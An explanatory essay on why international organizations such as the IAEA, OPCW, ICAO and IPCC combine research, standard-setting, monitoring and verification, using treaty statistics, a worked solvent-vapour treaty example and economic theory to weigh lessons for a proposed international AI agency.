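# Why international organizations combine research, standards, monitoring and verification, and how the functions help or hinder one another

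## The four functions and what it means to combine them

International organizations are bodies that governments set up by agreement to deal with matters that cross borders, such as air travel, epidemics, food safety and nuclear weapons. Much of their work falls into four functions. They carry out research or assess the research of others, set standards, and monitor what states and companies do. In some fields they also verify, which means they check evidence and judge whether a state has kept a promise. Many organizations perform several of these functions, and several proposals for an international AI agency would give one body two or more of them. Whether that is wise depends on what each function involves and what it means to combine them.

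Six organizations show how differently governments have arranged this work:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check what states declare about their nuclear material.
- The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose checks the United Nations has ranked as the most far-reaching in any disarmament agreement.
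- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes safety standards for international flight.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments.
- The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can declare an international health emergency, an early-warning power that *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests as a model for AI.
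- The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which WHO runs jointly with the UN's food agency, writes food standards that countries are free to adopt or ignore.

### Research and standards

An invented treaty makes the functions easier to tell apart. Suppose paint factories in ten neighbouring countries release a solvent vapour that the wind carries across borders. Epidemiologists produce new knowledge when they follow 20,000 people in towns downwind for six years and find more lung disease where the vapour is thickest. The ten governments then appoint a panel of scientists, who read that study and sixty others, discard the ones with poor measurements, and report with high confidence that the vapour harms people. The panel assesses knowledge that other people produced and takes no measurements of its own.

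Assessing existing studies and producing new ones both count as research, but they need different institutions. The IPCC only assesses existing studies. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write its reports from published literature, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), and a companion fact sheet (IPCC, 2024) adds that the IPCC runs no climate models and takes no measurements. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, produces new knowledge, which costs its members more than a billion Swiss francs a year, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). An assessment panel is cheaper, but it depends on studies that others have done. *International AI Institutions* reports the worry that a panel on digital technology would struggle for this reason, because researchers often cannot access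 the data. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, accordingly list AI safety research and consensus-building about AI's risks as separate functions and sketch a separate institution for each.

After receiving the panel's report, the ten governments agree that no factory may release more than 50 kilograms of solvent vapour a day, averaged over a calendar month and excluding days on which the factory restarts its furnace. This cap is a standard, a stated rule or technical specification for judging conduct. The governments also promise in the treaty's preamble to strive for clean air. That promise is a political principle, and no measurement could show that a country had broken it.

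Disarmament texts include both vague requirements and ones specific enough for an inspector to check. In 1978 the UN General Assembly declared that disarmament agreements should provide for "adequate measures of verification satisfactory to all parties concerned". Ten years later a UN commission agreed on sixteen more detailed principles. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, and a London research centre, VERTIC, says that some of the sixteen contradict one another, so nobody could apply them all in full. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was more specific. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy every ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

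A standard need not be binding. The Codex food standards are detailed but entirely voluntary. ICAO's standards fall between voluntary and binding. Its council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and member states must then comply unless they notify ICAO that they disapprove or do things differently. ICAO cannot enforce its standards, but according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, states widely accept them as the norm and have incorporated them into national law.

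### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring is the regular collection of information about conduct or conditions, without judging compliance. Under the solvent treaty, a sensor in every chimney records the flow of vapour each hour, and national agencies pass the figures to the treaty's secretariat. In June the figures for one factory average 66 kilograms a day, above the cap of 50, but monitoring does not determine whether the factory has broken the rule.

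An inspector visits, tests the sensor with a reference gas and finds that it overstates the flow by 20 percent. The true average is 55 kilograms a day, or 1,650 kilograms over the month. The inspector also finds that the factory restarted its furnace on two days in June, releasing 300 kilograms. The treaty excludes those two days, and the other 28 average about 48 kilograms. A committee of the ten governments studies the inspector's report and concludes that the factory stayed within the cap. Together, the inspector and the committee have carried out verification, which means judging from independently checked evidence whether a party has kept a particular commitment.

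Writers use "monitoring" and "verification" differently, which can mislead readers. UNIDIR and VERTIC treat monitoring as one part of verification, which they define as the whole process of gathering and analysing information to judge compliance. They concede that no authority settles the vocabulary of arms control and that negotiators choose whatever terms will attract consensus. Ho and colleagues use "monitor compliance" to cover audits, evaluations, certificates and licences, although auditing a company against a standard is verification.

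There are two good reasons to distinguish monitoring from verification. First, much monitoring does not involve checking whether anyone has kept a commitment. The World Meteorological Organization, for instance, tracks weather and climate trends. Second, observers may collect excellent information and still leave the question of compliance open. Podvig and Woolf (2019) describe an example in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*. In the early 1980s, the United States spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Soviet officials replied that this radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and proposed a definition of the country's periphery that would include the site. Although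 American monitoring had worked, the dispute about compliance continued until the Soviet Union admitted the violation.

A single organization can also assign collecting facts and judging them to different bodies. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, as published by its organization, the CTBTO, requires inspectors to collect and document facts relevant to a suspected explosion and bars them from seeking unrelated information. If a laboratory analyses their samples, the results go to the inspected state for comment, and then to an Executive Council and all the other member states. The council, made up of governments, decides what the findings mean for compliance. The OPCW has a similar council, and the Board of Governors has the same role at the IAEA. Podvig and Woolf, writing about bilateral treaties, likewise warn that compliance assessments are almost always a matter of judgment and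 sometimes depend on politics.

Enforcement comes after verification and consists of the consequences that others impose on a party found to have broken a commitment. If the June figures had held up, the other nine governments might have barred that country's paint from their markets. UNIDIR and VERTIC use the word more narrowly, to mean the power to coerce a state into compliance, which they reserve for the UN Security Council. The IAEA, for example, reports non-compliance with its nuclear safeguards to the Security Council, which has the enforcement powers. Verification has some value even without enforcement. UNIDIR and VERTIC point out that a cheat can never be sure of escaping notice, and that an honest state gains an official way to show its good conduct. But they hold that verification deters more when sanctions are likely to follow, and that it does little to deter a government that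 does not mind being caught.

### Three meanings of "together"

The claim that two functions go together can mean three different things.

Combining two functions can mean that one organization performs both. If the secretariat of a solvent treaty owns the chimney sensors and employs the inspectors, the governments have combined monitoring with verification.

Combining two functions can mean that one regime contains both. A regime is the set of rules and bodies that govern one issue, whether or not they form one organization. American and Russian nuclear arms control was for decades a regime in which a shared organization did hardly any of the work. The treaties set the standards, and each side monitored the other with satellites, data exchanges and later inspections. Each side then verified compliance itself because, as Podvig and Woolf stress, the two governments never created an autonomous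 organization to collect data or settle disputes. They had only joint commissions in which their representatives could raise complaints.

Combining functions can also mean linkage, in which one function uses another's output or affects the other's incentives. The inspector who corrected the June figures relied on the sensor's readings, and would have done so no matter who owned the sensor.

Combining functions in one organization does not guarantee that they will be linked, as the IAEA's experience before 1991 suggests. The agency had an inspectorate and also ran a large database of nuclear literature. Yet its inspectors could not consider open sources such as press reports when they assessed compliance, according to Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections*. They had to rely on what states declared and on what they found during inspections. They therefore could not use the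 published material in the agency's own database as evidence. Iraq's weapons programme, which the inspectors failed to detect, compiled lists of documents from that database, according to *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons*.

Nothing here shows that the database held clues to the Iraqi programme, or that the agency's departments hid data from each other. The ban on open sources was also not the only weakness. The IAEA has since described a wider mistake, the lack of measures to detect activities that a state had not declared. Governments responded by linking functions the agency already combined, without reorganizing its departments. In 1997 they adopted the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and more access, and by 2003 UNIDIR and VERTIC listed the IAEA among the bodies with explicit permission to collect and analyse open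 sources.

The reverse also happens. The test-ban treaty relies on a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear explosions. The CTBTO text assigns each station to a state, with Paso Flores assigned to Argentina, Alice Springs to Australia and Lahti to Finland. The stations send their data to an international centre in Vienna, where analysts depend every day on stations run by other institutions. The treaty organization gives host states technical help. Climate policy has a looser link of this kind. The IPCC publishes methods for estimating a country's greenhouse gas emissions, and governments use them to prepare the inventories they owe under a separate treaty, the UN climate convention.

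In its white paper on AI, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination recommends linking the functions of an AI regime without bundling them in one organization. It says the functions must be "closely interlinked and mutually reinforcing", and some pages later it recommends spreading them across several organizations. These recommendations are compatible, but the advice may still not be sound. A working group of more than 40 UN bodies prepared the paper, and those bodies have an obvious interest in an arrangement that leaves a role for many of them.

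### Complementarity, dependence and trade-off

Two functions are complementary when performing one increases the benefit of performing the other. Chimney sensors would be of some use without a cap, since doctors would like to know what people in the towns are breathing. Once there is a cap, inspectors can also use the sensors to decide which factories to visit, so installing them brings a larger gain. Economists have a formal test for this, and here it would compare how much the sensors add with and without a cap.

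Dependence is a stronger relation, in which one function cannot work properly unless another does. The committee of ten governments cannot judge whether a factory obeyed an unwritten cap, and it will struggle if the cap is badly written. Podvig and Woolf trace many of the early disputes between Washington and Moscow to vague or ambiguous treaty language. Dependence can be one-way, because verification needs a standard, but governments can adopt a standard without arranging for anyone to verify compliance, as they have in the Codex case. A function can also depend on one carried out by a different organization, as the case of the analysts in Vienna shows.

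A trade-off exists when doing more of one function reduces the amount or quality of another. Sometimes the functions compete for money. For example, the salaries of the solvent treaty's inspectors may come from funds that would otherwise have paid for health studies. In other cases, one function weakens the trust that another depends on. A factory manager who gladly shared records with epidemiologists may withhold them after learning that the inspectors will see the same figures.

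Two functions can support each other and still trade off against each other. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that credible verification encourages most states to join a treaty, because it assures them that the others will comply, but deters a few that fear the intrusion. Those few are sometimes the states that matter most. Mayhew and colleagues relate that the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests around 1960 but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, and in 1963 settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each could check from a distance with its own equipment. This narrower standard left underground testing legal, because a complete ban would have required more intrusive verification than the two governments could agree on.

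## How often international organizations combine functions

The strongest version of the idea that functions go together is that an international organization that performs one of the four functions usually performs the others as well. Counting organizations would settle whether this is true, but writers on AI governance seldom count them, and most make different claims. Some argue that the functions work better in combination, and others argue that a new AI body could combine them. Either claim could be true even if hardly any existing organization combines the functions.

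### What writers on AI have claimed

The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's white paper describes interlinked functions as a condition for an effective AI regime. Its working group reviewed the literature, interviewed experts from UN bodies and did desk research on existing institutions, but did not count how many of them perform which functions. The group studied several organizations because it concluded that no single approach would suit every function.

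Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos discuss combinations more directly in *International AI Institutions*. They sort institutions into seven models, among them scientific consensus-building, enforcement of standards, joint research and the distribution of benefits. Their introduction asks whether advanced AI might need a "hybrid" institution with a dual mandate, meaning a legal duty both to promote an activity and to oversee it, as the IAEA has. Later they observe that many of the functions are compatible, and they suggest four hybrids for further research:

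- a scientific consortium that assesses knowledge, runs joint research and shares the benefits;
- a forum that builds scientific and political consensus, and perhaps handles emergencies;
- a regulator that coordinates policy and also monitors and verifies;
- a control body that combines export controls with control over access to the technology, and perhaps monitoring and verification.

Maas and Villalobos do not say how many existing organizations resemble any of the four. Two functions can be compatible without any government having combined them, so compatibility does not show that a combination is common.

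*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that several proposals combine functions from the IAEA, the IPCC, CERN and ICAO in a new design. This is weak evidence that existing organizations don't usually perform the whole set of functions, because if they did, a designer would have less need to borrow from four of them. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert case studies with the company's own commentary, offers similar evidence. It lists four bodies that set standards or codes of conduct: ICAO, the IAEA, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, and the Financial Stability Board, which watches for threats to the world's financial system. It describes CERN and the IPCC as institutions that support research. Microsoft concluded that choosing the right functions matters more than choosing an institution to copy.

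### The trouble with famous examples

Writers on AI governance keep citing the same few international organizations. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) again presented the IAEA, with its inspections and technical assistance, as a source of lessons for AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) complained that analysts had listed many institutional analogies for AI but seldom examined their relevance in detail.

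This habit creates a selection problem. People who want to control a dangerous technology look for organizations with staff, money and legal powers. These organizations tend to have several functions, so a list of them will make combining functions look common even if it is rare among international organizations overall.

*International AI Institutions* covers 35 commonly cited examples and 24 neglected ones, far more than most writers consider. Maas and Villalobos leave out treaties that create no institution, as well as courts, relief agencies and other types of body that people rarely propose for AI. That selection is sensible for reviewing proposals, but it cannot show how often international organizations combine functions.

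Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, calls the best-known international agreements and their organizations "just the tip of the iceberg". Nearly 200,000 international agreements and updates to agreements are in force, and about 500 new agreements took effect in 2013. The average agreement in her sample does not create an intergovernmental body.

### Ten well-known bodies

Even the well-known bodies differ considerably in the functions they combine. The table below covers nine organizations and one treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has only a small support office. It adds the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies rather than governments. "Limited" means that the body does the work only on a small scale, on request, or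 as a by-product of other work.

| Body | Research | Standards | Monitoring | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Yes: runs laboratories and coordinates research | Yes: nuclear safety standards | Yes: collects states' reports on nuclear material | Yes: inspects nuclear sites |
| OPCW | Limited: a scientific board reviews advances in chemistry | Limited: members add detail to the convention's rules | Yes: collects yearly declarations | Yes: inspects plants and the destruction of weapons |
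| ICAO | Limited: assesses aviation's environmental effects | Yes: aviation standards | Yes: collects safety data | Yes: audits states' safety oversight |
| IMO | Limited: commissions studies, for example of ships' emissions | Yes: rules on ship safety and pollution | Yes: collects data on ships' fuel use | Yes: audits member states |
| WHO | Yes: runs a cancer research agency and reviews evidence | Yes: health regulations and guidelines | Yes: tracks disease outbreaks | Limited: joins reviews of countries' readiness that governments request |
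| FATF | Limited: studies how criminals launder money | Yes: recommendations for national laws | Yes: follows countries' progress | Yes: members evaluate one another |
| IPCC | Yes: assesses published science | Limited: methods for emissions inventories | No | No |
| CERN | Yes: runs physics experiments | No | No | No |
| ISO | No | Yes: voluntary technical standards | No | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Yes: bans biological weapons | Limited: states exchange reports about themselves | No |

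Six of the ten organizations perform all four functions at least to a limited degree, but only the IAEA has a plain "yes" in every column. Standards, monitoring and verification appear together more often than they appear with research. The IMO, ICAO and the FATF write rules, collect information and check their members, but do only modest research.

The table also makes the IAEA look more unified than it is. The agency both sets standards and verifies, but for the most part it does not verify compliance with its own standards. Its inspectors account for nuclear material under safeguards agreements. They do not enforce the agency's safety standards for reactors, and IAEA teams review the safety of a power plant when its government invites them.

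### What counts of treaties show

A random sample avoids favoring well-known agreements. Koremenos drew 234 agreements at random from the UN Treaty Series, in which governments register their treaties, on economics, the environment, human rights and security. One set of coders described the problem behind each agreement and another recorded its provisions, as she explains in the book's introduction, *(Re)discovering the continent*. In a later chapter, *Monitoring provisions*, she reports that 60 percent of the agreements call for monitoring. The share is 89 percent for disarmament agreements and zero for monetary ones.

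Since almost any treaty contains commitments, the 60 percent is roughly the share of regimes that pair rules with monitoring. The figure is generous because *Information and International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala 2010), a draft that uses 235 agreements, counts complaint procedures as monitoring. A typical investment treaty qualifies because a foreign company can take the host government to arbitration, even if nobody regularly collects information. The next table separates regular monitoring from the broader category. Its last two columns convert the draft's percentages back into whole numbers of agreements.

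| Field | Agreements | Any monitoring | Regular monitoring | On-site inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Environment | 43 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Human rights | 42 | 24 | 16 | 3 |
| Security | 47 | 29 | 22 | 15 |
| All four fields | 235 | 134 | 76 | 25 |

Some form of monitoring exists in 57 percent of these agreements, 32 percent have regular monitoring, and about 11 percent provide for on-site inspections. Verification looks rarer still where states report on themselves. Of the 53 agreements with self-reporting, about 31 name nobody to verify the reports.

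International organizations play a smaller part in monitoring than the bold claim suggests, and states do most of it. An existing intergovernmental organization monitors compliance in about 39 of the 235 agreements, and a body that the agreement creates does so in about 31. Together these make up at most about 30 percent of the sample, since some agreements may use both. The book says that a far higher share of human rights agreements, 63 percent, delegate monitoring to an existing organization. The draft's numbers match that figure only as a share of the 24 human rights agreements that include monitoring. As a share of all 42 human rights agreements, the figure is 36 percent.

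Koremenos (2008) found in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* that almost half of agreements delegate something to a third party. The task they delegate most often is settling disputes, which is not one of the four functions discussed here.

Some weaknesses in these numbers make combination look rarer than it is. Treaty texts leave out much of what happens in practice. For example, governments monitor one another with satellites and seismic sensors, which treaties usually don't mention. Koremenos and Raustiala also cite a 1998 study of environmental agreements, which found that much of the reviewing took place outside formal legal structures. The Helsinki Commission, which oversees pollution control in the Baltic Sea, reviewed how states carried out commitments they had made at the IMO under a different legal instrument. A coder who read only one of the treaties would miss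 this link.

Koremenos and Raustiala did not weight the four fields by their share of the world's treaties, so their totals describe the sample, not international law as a whole. The sample includes an agreement between the United States and Ecuador to finance educational exchanges, which has little need for inspections. Someone designing controls on dangerous AI would learn more from the disarmament agreements. Eight of those nine have monitoring and five involve an existing organization, but nine is a very small number. The sample also contains only agreements that took effect, so it leaves out talks that collapsed because the parties could not agree on inspections.

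In a preliminary analysis, Koremenos and Raustiala estimated that agreements are more likely to include monitoring when governments cannot easily tell whether others are complying. With no other obstacle to cooperation, the predicted probability was 44 percent when governments could easily tell and 92 percent when they could not. An average across all treaties is therefore a poor guide to how common monitoring is in a field where cheating is easy to hide.

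Researchers have coded environmental treaties more than any other kind, and Université Laval's *Other codings of IEA design features* gathers the results of many separate projects. In one set of 211 treaties, 147 have monitoring provisions and 65 have enforcement provisions. Without a cross-tabulation, these totals do not show how often the two appear in the same treaty. The overlap could be as small as one treaty, because 147 and 65 add up to one more than 211, or as large as 65, if every treaty with enforcement provisions also has monitoring provisions.

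Al-Abdulrazzak and colleagues (2017) coded 266 multilateral treaties on the oceans for *Opportunities for improving global marine conservation through multilateral treaties*. Half of the treaties require periodic scientific review by experts, but only 13 percent have specific mechanisms such as compliance committees or rules for boarding and inspecting ships, so at most 13 percent can combine both. Another project in the Laval collection examines the tasks that states delegate under 152 treaties. Implementation accounts for 55 percent, rule-making for 22 percent and monitoring for 12 percent. These shares and two smaller ones add up to 100 percent, so they appear to be shares of all delegated tasks, not of treaties.

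Two other research projects study units larger than a single treaty. The International Regimes Database of Breitmeier, Young and Zürn describes whole environmental regimes, which makes it better suited to finding functions that several bodies share. Hooghe, Marks and their co-authors study organizations and distinguish task-specific ones from general-purpose ones by the range of policy fields they cover. A task-specific organization can still perform several functions. The IAEA, for example, deals with one field and performs all four functions in it.

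### Do the exceptions hold up?

Four of the ten bodies in the first table do no verification and little or no monitoring. Whether they count against the claim depends on whether other bodies in the same regime perform the missing functions.

The IPCC is a specialized body within a climate regime that combines research, rules, monitoring and some checking. Governments make their climate commitments under the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement, and submit reports that expert teams review.

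ISO's standards are closely linked to verification, but ISO itself does no auditing and issues no certificates. A factory that wants to show it meets ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, hires an independent certification firm to audit it. Accreditation bodies check the certification firms, and ISO publishes standards for those firms too. Most of this verification is private and voluntary, and a company that never seeks a certificate may never be audited.

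CERN is an exception even on the broadest view. Its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results, but these rules apply only to CERN. No treaty limits the particle collision experiments that laboratories in Japan or the United States may run, so CERN has no foreign commitments to monitor or verify. French and Swiss authorities oversee radiation safety on the site, as they would at a national laboratory. Joint research can evidently continue for decades without the other three functions.

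The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder case because it contains a very serious commitment. Since 1975 it has banned states from developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares it with four other security arrangements. The convention's members share information voluntarily, discuss new science at review conferences and take up suspected violations through consultation, but they have no formal process for inspection or verification. The wider regime does not fill this gap. The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged use of biological weapons, but this power does not cover a secret factory whose weapons have not yet been used in an attack.

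The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, and the outside world learned of it from defectors. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification has undermined the treaty. That is plausible, but inspectors might not have found the Soviet programme, since IAEA inspectors failed to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before 1991. The convention does show that governments will ban a weapon of mass destruction and leave the ban unverified for half a century. The United States rejected a proposed verification method, citing concern for proprietary information.

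Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection. Inspectors can arrive on as little as 12 hours' notice, and the suspected state has no right to refuse them.

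## Why functions end up in the same organization

Governments may give one organization several functions because each makes the others more effective, or because the functions can share staff, laboratories or access to sites and so cost less to perform together. States that want different things may also have accepted one function in exchange for another. Or the organization may have taken on its functions one at a time over many years, without anyone planning the combination.

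Someone designing a new organization needs to know which of these explanations is right. If the IAEA's functions are complementary, a new body might work better with the same set. If they are left over from a bargain governments struck in the 1950s, copying them makes sense mainly for governments that face a similar bargain.

### Complementarity

*The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (Milgrom and Roberts 1990) used complementarity to explain why manufacturers were changing their equipment, products and organization at the same time. *Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts 1994) applied the idea to Japan. Foreign companies that copied single Japanese practices had often been disappointed, and Milgrom and Roberts argued that each practice relied on others the companies had not copied.

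Their definition, which they credit to the economist Francis Edgeworth, gives a formal test. Let V stand for the value that governments get from an arrangement. V(A,B) is the value with functions A and B both in place, V(A) and V(B) are the values with only one of them, and V(neither) is the value without either. A and B are complements if

V(A,B) − V(B) > V(A) − V(neither)

The left side is what A adds once B exists, and the right side is what A adds by itself. Milgrom and Roberts also allow the two sides to be equal, but the strict version used here excludes functions that have no effect on each other. Rearranging the inequality gives V(A,B) + V(neither) > V(A) + V(B), which stays the same if A and B are swapped. So if A complements B, B also complements A, whereas A can depend on B without B depending on A.

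Suppose a factory covered by the solvent treaty gains 10 by releasing too much vapour, and pays a penalty of 40 if the committee of governments catches it. With a vague promise of clean air and no sensors, the committee never catches anyone. With a precise cap but no sensors, an employee occasionally reports an obvious breach, and the chance of a penalty is 0.05. With sensors but no precise cap, the committee sees the figures but usually cannot agree on whether they are too high, so the chance is 0.10. With both, the chance is 0.40. The expected penalty is the chance multiplied by 40.

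| Functions in place | Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty | Greater than the gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | No |
| Precise standard only | 0.05 | 2 | No |
| Monitoring only | 0.10 | 4 | No |
| Both | 0.40 | 16 | Yes |

If V is the expected penalty, the standard adds 12 with monitoring (16 − 4) and 2 without it (2 − 0), so the two functions pass the test. Monitoring adds 14 with the standard and 4 without it. A manager who cares only about average profit will cheat unless both the standard and monitoring are in place.

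Costs make the pattern more awkward for reformers. Suppose that each function costs the governments 3 and that deterring the factory, which takes both functions, is worth 20 to them. Either function alone leaves them 3 worse off, while the two together leave them 14 better off. Milgrom and Roberts point out that when changes are complementary, each can be a loss on its own even though making them all is a gain. Since governments can seldom change everything at once, they may try one reform, see no benefit and give up.

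But the same two functions can also be substitutes. Suppose the probabilities in the table stay the same, but cheating gains the factory only 1. A precise standard alone then deters cheating, because the expected penalty is 2. Monitoring alone does too, so once the governments have either function, adding the other deters nobody new. Whether standards and monitoring are complements therefore depends on how tempting the violation is and on what each function can achieve alone.

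### Why complementary functions can stay apart

The result in the example is the same whoever owns the sensors. If one body wrote the cap and another ran the sensors and passed on the readings, the chance of a penalty would still be 0.40.

Economists have studied this problem in companies. Klein and Lien (2009), in *Diversification, Industry Structure, and Firm Strategy*, observe that every supply chain involves complementary activities, yet only some supply chains belong to a single firm. A bakery needs flour but doesn't have to own a mill. Merging is necessary only if transaction costs, meaning the costs of making and enforcing agreements, prevent separate firms from getting the benefits of complementary activities by contract. That may happen because nobody can foresee everything a contract should cover, or because a court cannot tell whether each side did what it promised.

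Governments can also separate complementary functions, as they do in world trade. The World Trade Organization (WTO) judges whether a country has broken trade rules, but leaves the injured country to retaliate within set limits. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, describe centralized judgment and decentralized enforcement as complementary. The judgment makes retaliation more useful because other countries can see that the retaliation is a response to a violation, not a new violation.

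To get from complementarity to a single organization, one must add a premise about what goes wrong when the functions are apart. There are at least three candidates:

- **Transaction costs.** The standards body might redefine the cap and need different sensors, and the sensor network might refuse to pay for them.
- **Secrecy.** Factories might agree to release their figures to one secretariat but not to several.
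- **Trust.** The committee might doubt the readings of a network that one member's government runs.

These premises are often plausible, but they need their own evidence, and the losses must be large enough to matter. In the example, the factory obeys as long as the chance of a penalty exceeds 10/40, or 0.25. If slow data-sharing between two bodies reduced that chance from 0.40 to 0.30, the factory would still obey.

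The need for secrecy can give companies a reason to merge. Klein and Lien report the argument that managers tell their own headquarters things they would not tell investors, because rivals would hear them too. It is less clear whether secrecy favours combining functions in an international organization. A state might reveal more to a single agency it trusts, but it might also tell scientists less if they share an office with inspectors.

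Unlike companies, two international organizations can't easily get a court to enforce a data-sharing contract between them, which strengthens the case for combining their functions. But many of the same governments belong to both organizations and can instruct them to cooperate.

Combining functions also has drawbacks. Klein and Lien mention weaker incentives and greater complexity in diversified firms, and one function may distort another when the same managers run both. A single organization is justified if separating the functions would do more harm than combining them. Separation could do more harm when the functions complement one another, but combining them could still be worse.

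### Shared costs

Functions can also save money by sharing resources, even if neither makes the other more effective. Economists call such savings economies of scope. Klein and Lien trace part of the idea to the economist Edith Penrose, who noticed in 1959 that firms often have spare capacity. Capacity is left over because some resources, such as trucks, come only in large units, and because experienced staff learn to do their work in less time.

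Suppose a laboratory costs 12 million euros a year and can analyse 3,000 samples. The solvent treaty's inspectors collect 1,000 samples a year, and epidemiologists collect another 1,000. Sharing one laboratory would save them 12 million euros a year compared with running one each.

The main objection comes from the economist David Teece, as summarized by Klein and Lien. The owner of a laboratory can rent out its spare capacity, so spare capacity explains why two activities should share the laboratory but not why one organization should perform both. If a rental contract costs 1 million euros a year to manage, a separate health institute and the treaty secretariat still save 11 million between them.

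Some inspectorates use equipment and expertise that their organizations do not own. The OPCW sends samples to national laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests. The IAEA has its own laboratory for inspection samples at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, but it also uses laboratories in member states.

Other resources, such as know-how and access to sites, are harder to rent. Much know-how exists in the habits of people who have worked together for years. A government that admits treaty inspectors has not agreed to admit researchers from a separate institute, so an organization that does both inspection and research might get more from a single visit. However, governments sometimes forbid combining the two, as they did when they barred test-ban inspectors from seeking unrelated information.

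Koremenos and colleagues note a different kind of sharing, in which states pool the cost of a single function. International economic organizations have large research departments partly so that each member doesn't have to collect the same information. This is a good reason to centralize research, but not a reason to put it in the same organization as inspections.

If V includes costs, a combination can also pass the formal test because its functions share costs. In the laboratory example, adding research to an existing inspectorate saves the 12 million euros that a second laboratory would have cost, so research has a higher net value with the inspectorate than without it. This saving does not make the inspectors better at catching cheats. Explaining why a combination succeeds therefore requires measuring effectiveness and cost separately.

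### Issue linkage

Negotiators can combine issues simply because no deal would pass otherwise. Suppose two governments are considering inspections and technical assistance. The first would gain 6 from inspections and lose 2 by paying for assistance. The second would lose 3 from inspections and gain 5 from assistance. Each proposal would fail by itself because one government would lose from it, but the two together would leave the first government 4 better off and the second 2 better off.

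Inspections have a total value of 3 (6 − 3), and so does assistance (5 − 2). The package is worth 6, the sum of the two, so the proposals are not complementary. Assistance only needs to persuade the second government to accept inspections, even if it does nothing to improve them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty used the same approach, offering peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

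The political scientist Ernst Haas argued in *Why Collaborate?* (1980) that governments redefine and connect issues as their knowledge and goals change. He called linkage tactical when negotiators join unrelated matters for leverage, and substantive when they agree on how the matters are connected and share a goal that requires dealing with them together. Fragmented linkage falls between the two: a coalition agrees on a broad goal but lacks agreed knowledge of how to reach it. By this account, research can itself cause linkage, because governments may conclude from it that two problems they had treated separately have one cause.

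The law of the sea, which covers fishing, seabed mining and much else, shows how hard it is to classify real cases. Haas called this package premature and thought its topics had little in common except the sea. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post, quotes his passage and rejects his view outright. Koremenos and colleagues say that governments could not settle jurisdiction over coastal waters without also settling fishing rights, but that some of the other topics had little in common.

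Koremenos and colleagues assume that states design institutions deliberately to serve their interests. They conjecture that agreements will cover more issues when the members are numerous and have diverse interests, when the benefits and burdens of cooperation fall on different states, and when the temptation to cheat is strong. Linking issues can deter cheating because a state that breaks one promise risks losing something else it values. For example, a US tariff on European wine might provoke a European tariff on American beef.

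Linkage also has drawbacks, which is why governments don't link every issue. More issues take longer to negotiate, any government can hold up the package to demand extra benefits, and failure on one issue can cause the others to fail.

Two further objections matter more here. First, Koremenos and colleagues explain the range of issues in an agreement, not the range of functions in an organization. An agreement could cover trade, fisheries and pollution and provide only monitoring for all three. Second, a bargain needs a common agreement but not a common organization. The two governments in the example could assign inspections to one body and assistance to another. They would need a single body only if they feared that one half of the deal would otherwise go ahead without the other. Even then, a rule that withheld assistance until the inspectors had reported might remove that fear more easily.

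### Gradual expansion

The remaining explanation is that functions can come together without a grand bargain or overall plan. *A Working Peace System* (1943), by the political theorist David Mitrany, proposed that governments build peace by cooperating on practical tasks such as transport and disease control, an approach that became known as functionalism. Mitrany expected successful cooperation to spread from one task to the next. But he wanted each task to determine the form of its own organization, so his theory predicts a growing number of specialized bodies more clearly than it predicts functions combining in one body. He also used "functions" to mean fields of practical work, not kinds of activity such as monitoring.

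In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, Haas described "spillover", in which cooperation on one task creates problems that governments can solve only by cooperating on another. Interest groups and officials who gain from the first step then push for the second. The same process could add functions to an organization. For example, governments that adopt a cap on solvent vapour might install sensors to measure what factories release. If the readings look suspicious and factory managers dispute them, the secretariat might then hire inspectors to check them.

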